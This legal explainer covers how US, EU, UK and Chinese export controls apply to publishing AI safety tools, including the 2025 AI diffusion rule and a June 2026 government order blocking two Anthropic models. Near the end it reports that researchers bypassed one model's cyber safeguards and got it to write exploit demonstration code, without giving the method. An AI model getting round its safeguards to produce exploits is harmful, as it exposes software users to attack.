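Under section 744.6 of the EAR, US persons may not "support" any of the activities below without a licence. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States, and anyone in the country.

| Activity | Where the restriction applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except those on a list of exempt countries |
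| Missiles | Countries in group D:4 (missile concerns) or E:2 (embargoed) |
| Chemical or biological weapons | Worldwide |
| Whole plants for making certain chemical weapons precursors | Countries outside the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on such materials |
| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and the countries in groups E:1 and E:2 |

eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include sending an item from one foreign country to another when the item is not subject to the EAR and the sender knows it will be used in one of these activities. Support also includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such an activity. Under the EAR, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

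Published files get no general exemption from these prohibitions. BIS excluded published information and software from the extra restrictions on helping to make advanced chips, which are in the same section, but it stated no such exclusion for weapons and military intelligence. A US person who carries a published classifier from Singapore to a missile laboratory in China could therefore need a licence, even though the laboratory could have downloaded the same file.

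Ordinary posting is still very different from helping a particular user. Suppose a US company puts a text classifier on Hugging Face and a Chinese military-intelligence unit downloads it. The company has probably not supported the unit, because it has no contract with the unit and has done nothing specifically for it. This is not certain, because the section does not define "service" and does not require the company to intend the benefit.

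If the unit asked the company to tune the classifier to pick out useful messages from intercepted mail, the company would be performing a service that it knows will benefit military intelligence. It would need a licence even if its engineers used only published code and gave their advice by telephone. Publishing the tuned version would not remove the licence requirement. BIS reviews licence applications for such services with a presumption of denial. For the weapons activities, it refuses a licence if the support would make a material contribution.

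The answer can differ for a customer on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive specified items subject to the EAR. A listed surveillance company is not automatically a military-intelligence user, so section 744.6 may not cover advice to it. But if engineers in the United States tune the classifier and send the company the new weights privately, those weights are an unpublished item subject to the EAR. The listing can then require a licence even if the weights are only EAR99.

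Section 744.6 also does not cover ordinary armed forces unless their work falls into one of the listed activities, although other EAR rules restrict sending them certain items. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a BIS proposal, would have closed much of this gap by adding military users, military production and intelligence users more broadly. As of August 2026, the regulation did not include those additions. BIS could make them without a new statute, because Congress has already given it authority over US persons' activities relating to specific foreign military, security or intelligence services.

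The duty also falls on individuals. An American researcher who takes a job at a foreign laboratory could need a licence for the job if the laboratory works for one of the covered programmes. BIS can notify a person that a planned activity needs a licence, but not receiving a notice is no defence. If the arms, nuclear or sanctions rules already prohibit the activity or require a licence for it, those rules apply instead of section 744.6.

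### Sanctions

The Berman amendment is the main exemption for published material from Treasury's sanctions. In it, Congress barred the President from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings.

An open classifier or dataset has a reasonable claim to the exemption, but the question is unsettled. A dataset of written questions resembles a book. Weights are a harder case because they are both information and a working tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, describes a hosted model and its outputs as "arguably" informational materials and reports that one litigant had already made that argument in court.

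The exemption is weaker for services. Treasury applies it to existing material, but not to creating or substantially altering material for a sanctioned customer. As the Harvard essay notes, the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. A company that leaves its classifier on a public page is therefore in a much stronger position than one that hosts the same classifier for a sanctioned bank, adapts it to the bank's data or sells the bank a support contract. Those services do not become lawful just because the bank can download the file for free.

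## Releasing from the EU, the UK or China

The United States, the UK and every EU country except Cyprus belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so their rules on public material have the same source. China is not a member and has its own system, which it began to tighten in October 2026.

A safety tool that is already public rarely needs a licence in the EU, the UK or China. The rules for drafts vary more. In China, a developer may also have to register a listed technology before releasing it for the first time.

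### The Wassenaar notes

Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar list of dual-use items set the rules for public material. Global Affairs Canada reproduces both in its guide to Canadian controls. The General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, as well as software that shops sell from stock to anyone, if buyers can install it without much help from the supplier.

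Material is in the public domain if it "has been made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and copyright does not count as a restriction. The US definition uses almost the same words, so a ban on redistribution raises the same doubts in the EU as in the US.

The Wassenaar notes exempt material that has already been made public and, unlike the US rules, have no provision for drafts. On a strict reading, a controlled file is therefore still controlled at the moment its author uploads it.

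The Dutch government took roughly this view in 2012, when it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper on transmissible bird flu to the journal *Science*. A district court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the main question open. The case matters most for datasets like Release D, because the control lists include many dangerous pathogens but not ordinary safety classifiers.

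The research exemption is also narrower than the American one. It covers basic scientific research, which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a practical aim, and most safety tools have a practical aim. The exemption appears only in the technology note, so it doesn't cover software.

The Wassenaar notes are less restrictive than US law on encryption. Their exemption for public-domain software covers encryption products, although their exemption for shop-bought software does not. A developer in London can therefore post a compiled encryption program without its source code. In the United States, doing so could leave the program subject to the EAR.

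### The EU and UK lists

EU Regulation 2021/821 copies the notes into Annex I, its list of controlled items, where the software note overrides every software entry. The EU updated the annex in November 2025 but did not change the general notes, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

Great Britain still uses the EU's previous regulation, 428/2009, which it kept as domestic law after Brexit. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) marks each entry that comes from Wassenaar with a W, which helps a developer see which entries other Wassenaar members are likely to share.

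Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have added AI model weights to its export control list in 2025 or 2026. A company in Paris can normally email a private classifier or autoencoder abroad without a licence. But both lists include the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, so the author of a toolkit like Release E should check any part that stays private.

Sending a file abroad electronically counts as an export under both systems. Neither has a general deemed-export rule, so a Chinese engineer can read private code in the Paris office without causing an export, but opening the same code on a trip to Beijing probably counts as one.

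### Catch-all powers in the EU and the UK

Both systems can also control items that are not on the list. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, exporters need a licence if the authorities tell them that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Article 8 extends similar rules to technical assistance, and Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights.

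Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The item must be specially designed for covert surveillance. An ordinary safety classifier does not meet this condition, but a version that a French company tuned to sort a foreign ministry's intercepted messages might.

The UK has its own controls on exports for weapons of mass destruction and military end uses, and in 2022 it extended the military end-use control to China. Great Britain has not adopted Article 5.

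The public-domain notes limit what the control list covers, but the catch-all powers apply to items outside that list. If a developer receives an official notice about a public file, the notes might therefore not exempt the file.

### China's two systems

China controls technology exports through its 2020 Export Control Law and a separate catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

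China's Export Control Law covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. In a 2026 report from the China Kennisnetwerk, a Dutch research network, Dechun Zhang and Ruoxin Su argue that earlier Chinese controls mainly followed international efforts against weapons proliferation, while the new law also gave Beijing a tool of economic policy.

China's Ministry of Commerce used the Export Control Law in October 2025 to control rare-earth technology. Announcement 62 (2025) counted process parameters and simulation data as technology, a description that would easily cover model weights. It applied to Chinese citizens and organisations as well as everyone in China. It also required a licence, under Article 12 of the law, for unlisted goods, technology or services if the exporter knew they would substantially help rare-earth work abroad. The ministry suspended the announcement a month later, but it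 could write a similar rule for AI.

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and on regulations about trade in technology. The ministry noted in Announcement 28 (2025) that the export control rules apply to any entry that is also a dual-use technology. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the text as of July 2025. The entries closest to AI cover personalised recommendation based on data analysis and interactive interfaces such as speech recognition. China added them in August 2020, when the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. None of these entries obviously describes a safety classifier or an autoencoder.

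To get an ordinary licence under the catalogue, an exporter needs a letter of intent from the authorities before negotiating seriously with a foreign buyer, and applies for the licence itself after signing a contract. A developer who wants to release a file publicly has no buyer or contract.

### What Beijing changed in 2026

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 8 July 2026 that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later, Xi Jinping called for more open source at a conference in Shanghai. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that the same speech demanded "security and controllability". It concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims, although some observers thought the speech had settled the matter.

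On 16 October, in Announcement 48 (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and took comments until 15 November. The table lists the AI entries most relevant here. Its descriptions come from *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) and the state news agency's *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Catalogue Revision* (Xie and Huang, 2026).

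| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data law | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data", the next class down | Restricted |
| Core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
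| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

Most safety tools fall far below the size thresholds, but the data entries apply to models of any size, according to *What the "Chinese AI Ban" Is About* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), an explanation from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A small classifier trained on sensitive government records could therefore be restricted or even prohibited.

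The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry counts future open releases as exports, but promises an automatic licence with almost no delay. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Export of 40 Technologies* (2026) makes the same distinction. US law requires no licence in either case.

In Rong's view, the exemption already protects DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but ranks in the top ten. DeepSeek has published the model's full weights under the permissive MIT licence. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the exemption does not protect it.

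An automatic licence probably wouldn't help with a prohibited technology, since Chinese law does not allow its export at all. For Release E, a Chinese team could probably make a quick filing and then publish a tool that finds vulnerabilities, but a tool that uses AI to write and vary malware might have to stay in China.

The catalogue changes were only proposals, but a registration duty took effect the same day and lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register a listed technology before they transfer ownership of it abroad, license it for foreign use or let its owner come under foreign control. The last requirement would cover deals like Meta's purchase of the AI agent company Manus, which the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo in April 2026. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice.

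An open-source licence presumably counts as a licence for foreign use. The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination country and expected price, none of which an open release has in any useful sense. Even so, Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The report gave no details of what they filed, so it is weak evidence of how demanding the process is. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download that week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

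Beijing moved in 2026 to supervise open releases but has not stopped them. Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply if it wished. That seems right, because once open release needs a licence, even an automatic one, the ministry can slow or refuse it without a new law.

### One toolkit, four contributors

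Suppose four researchers, in London, Paris, Beijing and California, build a safety toolkit together. It contains a small text classifier, interpretability code and a set of hacking tasks with working exploits. They develop it for six months in a private repository on a US-hosted site, then make the repository public under a licence that allows redistribution.

| Contributor | Before posting | After posting |
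|---|---|---|
| London | UK control list, especially intrusion software; any official end-use notice | UK end-use rules and sanctions when helping a particular user |
| Paris | Annex I; notices under Articles 4 and 5; French declaration rules for encryption | EU rules on technical assistance; EU sanctions |
| Beijing | The current catalogue; the draft list and registration; the Export Control Law | Registration for new listed technology; Article 12 of the Export Control Law |
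| California | EAR status of anything the team will keep private; encryption notice; arms and nuclear data | Section 744.6 on help to weapons programmes and military intelligence; US sanctions |

Most of the legal risk falls in the six months when the work is private. Because the servers are in the United States, a file that the London researcher uploads is subject to the EAR until the team publishes it. The US rule on drafts solves this if the team really intends to release everything, but it doesn't help under UK or EU law.

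Suppose the London researcher writes a script that delivers exploits to a target and falls under the intrusion-software entry. Uploading it is an export to the United States, which a general licence may cover. Letting the Beijing colleague open it is an export to China, which would probably need an individual licence. The researcher could keep the script on a machine in London until release day, but on the strict reading of "has been made available", the first public upload might need a licence too. The researcher would be wise to ask the UK licensing authority first.

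The Beijing researcher has a similar timing problem, because uploading a listed technology to a private foreign repository is not an open-source release, so the automatic licence for open-sourcing might not apply. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the researcher should register before giving the other three any technology on the draft list. That list probably includes an AI tool that finds new vulnerabilities, but not the classifier or interpretability code.

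A researcher's nationality can matter as well as their location. If the London researcher is American, section 744.6 still applies. If the Paris researcher is a Chinese citizen, a Chinese rule modelled on the rare-earth announcement would apply to them in France.

Once the toolkit is public, all four can share the posted files much more freely. The Beijing researcher may still have to register a later public fix if it contains listed technology, and anyone who sends a private fix abroad has to repeat their own country's checks.

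The team might also host the classifier on its own server and let people use it online. China's ministry does not count access through an app, a website or a programming interface as an export of technology. BIS long took a similar view of online software, but its June 2026 letter treated remote access to a model as a controlled release, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not concern small safety classifiers, but before putting an unpublished version online, the California researcher should check whether BIS has applied the same reasoning elsewhere.

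## What the 2025 AI diffusion rule would have controlled and how it ended

The AI diffusion rule put model weights on the Commerce Control List for 22 months, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt mostly with advanced chips but also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of the largest closed models. The entry's notes remain useful after its removal because they show in detail how BIS would decide which weights need a licence.

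### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless an exclusion applied. The count includes pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but excludes collecting and curating the data. China's draft catalogue of October 2026 also uses the 10²⁶ figure.

BIS explained the count with a small example. Take one layer of a network that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs, so that it has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. Passing one data point through the layer takes *N* multiplications and *N* additions, which makes 2*N* operations. Working backwards to correct the weights takes another 4*N*. Each data point therefore costs 6*N*, and a dataset of *D* points costs:

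operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

For a language model, *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, *N* is roughly the number in use.

A further note covered models trained on another model's output. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the training total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. When several unpublished models supplied the data, only the largest training run counted, and no operation counted twice. The note was presumably meant to stop developers from passing a large model's abilities to a small one that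 stayed under the threshold.

### Licences for covered weights

Exporters would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, including Canada. A new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), would have lifted the requirement for recipients based in the United States and 18 other places. The 18 were the UK, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). Close partners such as Switzerland, Poland and Israel were not on the list.

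AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an online archive's copy of the amended regulations, lists the conditions. The recipient and its ultimate parent company both had to be headquartered in a listed place. The recipient could then keep the weights in most countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The storage site also had to meet security standards that included a yearly outside audit, windowless server rooms, vetted staff, and devices that held no other organisation's data. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months had to run through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

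| Recipient of covered weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| British company, storing them in London | No licence if the site meets the security standards |
| British company, storing them in Brazil | The same |
| Brazilian company, storing them in São Paulo | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| London subsidiary of a Brazilian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
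| Shanghai office of a British company | Licence needed; the text is inconsistent on how BIS would review the application |

The last row is inconsistent because the regulation applied the presumption of denial based on where the end user was headquartered, while BIS's introduction to the rule used the destination. Only the regulation has legal force, so the British company might have avoided the presumption, though a licence would not have been guaranteed.

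Foreign staff would have been a smaller problem, because the deemed-export requirement exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in a listed place. A Chinese engineer permanently employed by a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the weights, but a visiting academic would not have qualified for the exemption.

### Weights trained abroad

The rule also covered weights that no American company had made. A foreign direct product rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR because it was made with US technology or equipment. The version for weights applied to any model covered by 4E091 that was trained outside the United States on listed chips or servers that were also subject to the EAR. BIS believed that training at this scale required advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology.

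For example, a French company that had trained a closed model in Paris on US-controlled chips, using more computation than the rule's compute threshold, would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on uncontrolled chips would not have removed that requirement.

BIS also warned cloud companies about customers inside the United States. If a cloud company trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of an Indian firm, for example, the subsidiary might well export the weights to India. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's export plans, and it risked aiding a violation if the customer exported the weights without a licence.

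BIS wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through an API (a connection that lets outside programs send requests to a hosted model). BIS's guidelines for approved data centres added that such access would be prohibited only if the government placed equivalent limits on computing in the United States. A foreign ministry could therefore have sent messages to a hosted safety classifier and received scores without a licence under 4E091, even if the classifier's weights had been covered.

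This fitted BIS's long-standing view of online software. That view applied only if foreign users could not download the software or otherwise receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### How the rule treated open weights

Entry 4E091 did not cover published model weights, whatever their size, and "published" had its usual meaning from section 734.7. A company could have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and posted the weights for everyone without needing a licence under 4E091. The guidelines for approved data centres separately exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

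Open models also raised the threshold for controlling closed ones. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the strongest published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. BIS assumed developers would use the most efficient published training methods, so the threshold could be lower than the number of operations actually used to train that open model. For example, suppose the strongest open model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but the most efficient published methods could produce an equally capable one with 3 × 10²⁶. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would not have been controlled.

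The threshold could rise but not fall, because BIS wanted to give exporters certainty. If researchers later found a way to match the same open model with only 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁶. A developer could apply the exclusion itself by relying on BIS guidance or on any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification.

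A third provision covered private models built from open ones. A developer could take published weights, train them further and keep the result private, and the result would stay outside the entry as long as the extra training did not exceed the higher of two limits:

- 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations
- 25% of the operations needed to match the strongest published model

In the example above, the figure of 3 × 10²⁶ would make the second limit 7.5 × 10²⁵, so that limit would apply. Law-firm summaries tend to simplify this calculation. The National Law Review bases the 25% on the operations used to train the most advanced open model, which would give 1.25 × 10²⁶ in the same example.

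BIS's introduction gives the first limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry, which is the law, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵. The higher figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶. Exceeding the allowance did not automatically bring a model under control, because its total training compute still had to reach the main threshold.

Few safety teams would have come near the allowance. A developer adapting an open model with 8 billion parameters could train it on about 520 trillion more tokens before using up the allowance of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of labelled messages takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one part in 500,000 of the allowance.

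### The government's reasons

BIS relied on assessments by other parts of the government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had warned that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks, military applications and mass surveillance. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view about weapons of mass destruction.

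BIS chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that a rival cannot easily reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design, or others can work it out, but training new weights at this scale takes thousands of advanced chips, which BIS also controlled. Someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. BIS's main reason for the presumption of denial was that a single theft could be permanent, since the thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere.

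BIS set the line at 10²⁶ training operations partly for practical reasons. It thought that models below the line already posed some concerning risks, but that controlling them would achieve little because their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It used training operations as a proxy for ability because more computing generally produces a better model when the design is held fixed, but it accepted that a better measure might appear later.

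BIS supported its general practice of not requiring licences for open weights partly by citing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency. Drawing on the report, BIS also committed to keep monitoring the risks and consider action if they grew.

BIS also concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. One benefit it named was that small independent groups could use open weights to study "model safety and trustworthiness" and to develop defences against AI-enabled attacks. BIS therefore supported open safety research while restricting closed models, but it based that support on the state of the technology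 in January 2025.

### A safety classifier under the rule

Take a private classifier with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The count is:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about 1/140 of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on more than 2,000 trillion tokens to reach it. If the developer published the classifier, the number of operations would not matter.

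The note on generated data could have changed this answer, because companies often train a small classifier on examples written by a larger model. If the 8-billion-parameter classifier was trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on 10 billion tokens of conversations generated by the company's closed flagship model, those conversations would make up less than 0.1% of the training. That is far below the 10% trigger, so the flagship's training would not count. The company would need almost 1.7 trillion generated tokens to pass the trigger.

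If a company trained a small classifier from scratch entirely on conversations generated by its flagship model, and published neither the conversations nor the flagship's weights, it would have had to add all the operations used to train the flagship to the classifier's total. A classifier small enough to run on a laptop could then have counted as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The company could have avoided this by publishing the conversations, because the note applied only to unpublished data.

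### An unreleased interpretability suite

An interpretability suite for a closed model, the private version of Release C, is the hardest case. If the closed model has a trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations by BIS's formula. If the model is also more capable than any open one, the rising threshold does not exclude it.

The developer now trains a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's activations, each of which is a list of 10,000 numbers. The autoencoder needs one set of weights to turn activations into features and another to turn them back:

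2 × (16 × 10⁶) × 10⁴ = 3.2 × 10¹¹ parameters

Training the autoencoder on 40 billion activations takes at most 7.7 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,300 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Training 100 such autoencoders would still take fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total.

But the autoencoder learns entirely from activations that the closed model produces. If those activations count as "data" generated by a model, they exceed the 10% trigger. The developer must then add about 8 × 10²² operations for producing the activations and 3 × 10²⁶ for training the closed model. The total is just over 3 × 10²⁶, so the autoencoder's parameters would be covered.

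The developer could reasonably have replied that including these operations would not serve the purpose of the count. BIS counted operations because they roughly indicate what a model can do, and an autoencoder can't write a sentence or plan an attack. It doesn't acquire the closed model's abilities the way a small chatbot trained on that model's answers might. The developer could also have argued that recording activations is collecting data, which the count leaves out, but that argument is weak because the note on generated data specifically adds such operations back.

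On the wording alone, though, the suite was probably covered. The note referred to data of any kind and did not limit "data" to text or a model's final answers. BIS never had to settle the question because it never enforced the entry. A careful developer would have asked for a classification before sending the files abroad.

Anthropic's 2026 method for turning activations into text trains altered copies of Claude. The count for an altered copy includes all the training behind the original, so the rule would have covered the copy whenever it covered the original, even without the note on generated data. Private autoencoders for an open model would almost certainly not have been controlled. Their developer would have counted the operations used to produce the activations, but not those used to train the open model, because its weights are published.

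For the closed-model suite, the rule would have made it harder to show the tools to outside experts before deciding on release than to publish them, which is odd as safety policy. The developer could have posted the whole suite for anyone to download, including laboratories in China, without a licence under 4E091. If it wanted to share the suite privately with a few British researchers, they would have needed storage fit for a frontier model's weights. If the researchers worked at a Swiss university, the developer would have needed a licence, and BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal.

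Releases D and E, the virology questions and the hacking toolkit, contain no learned parameters, so 4E091 would not have applied to either.

### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards.

BIS announced in May 2025, before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. Akin Gump's client alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, instructed its enforcement officials accordingly. People generally described the decision as a rescission, as the alert's title does, but BIS had not yet removed the text from the regulations, and entry 4E091 remained formally in force for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster note that this left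 exporters unsure about parts of the rule that had only codified earlier BIS guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the diffusion rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule applies immediately while the agency takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS could still change details in response.

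The November rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or "SI". Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires the new term, according to a footnote in the rule. The "advanced SI semiconductors" are therefore ordinary AI chips, and the rule doesn't depend on any model being smarter than people. BIS kept the old wording in the name "AI Diffusion Rule", so it helps to search the regulations for both terms. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also uses the new term.

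The November rule removed 4E091 and the worldwide licence requirement for chips, along with several licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, the two parts of the diffusion rule that survived are a licence exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The separate foreign direct product rule for weights covered only items in 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything.

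In place of the old system, BIS added narrower controls on computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies there. These provisions could affect a Chinese laboratory that rents computers abroad to train a safety tool, but they do not restrict the tool's weights.

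### What still applies to model weights

Since 19 November 2026, no entry on the Commerce Control List has covered model weights based on the computing used to train them. The private classifier and the private interpretability suite would probably both be EAR99, unless another entry described their contents. Their developer could normally send them to the Swiss university without a licence or special storage. The French company's weights would normally be outside the EAR, despite the chips it used.

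Unpublished American weights remained subject to the EAR after the entry was removed. A developer still needs to make the usual checks for an EAR99 item. BIS can also require a licence for one company's weights by sending an is-informed letter, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic did not depend on 4E091.

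## Blocking a model by government order: the Anthropic case of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to a running AI model using export controls for the first time. The Commerce Secretary did this in a letter to one company, Anthropic. The two models were closed and hosted, so the case settles little about how export controls apply to files anyone can download. But the government could send the same kind of letter to a developer that is about to release a safety tool.

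### From the letter to the lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

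On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. Lutnick set no end date, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

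The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models kept running.

The government issued the order because of a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the bypass could yield a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.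 Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

After a two-week review, Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, and the government does not appear to have published any technical findings.

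Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could provide it without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, apparently without a letter.

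The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of what is public about the terms comes from Anthropic. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also stops more innocent coding requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also made four commitments, some of which continued existing work:

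- to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

It is unclear whether the government demanded these commitments or Anthropic offered them. At first, only the approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic negotiated access for other partners. That may be why S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal.

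### The two powers behind the letter

BIS has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that a typical letter tells an exporter it needs a licence to deal with a particular customer. The letter takes effect at once, without a public comment period, and the government does not publish it. BIS often follows such letters with a public rule. The Anthropic letter was new in its breadth, covering every foreign person in the world.

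Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, in *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It lets BIS tell a company that "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR need a licence. To do so, BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item is headed for a military-intelligence use or user connected with one of the countries that section 744.6 also names for military intelligence, such as China and Russia.

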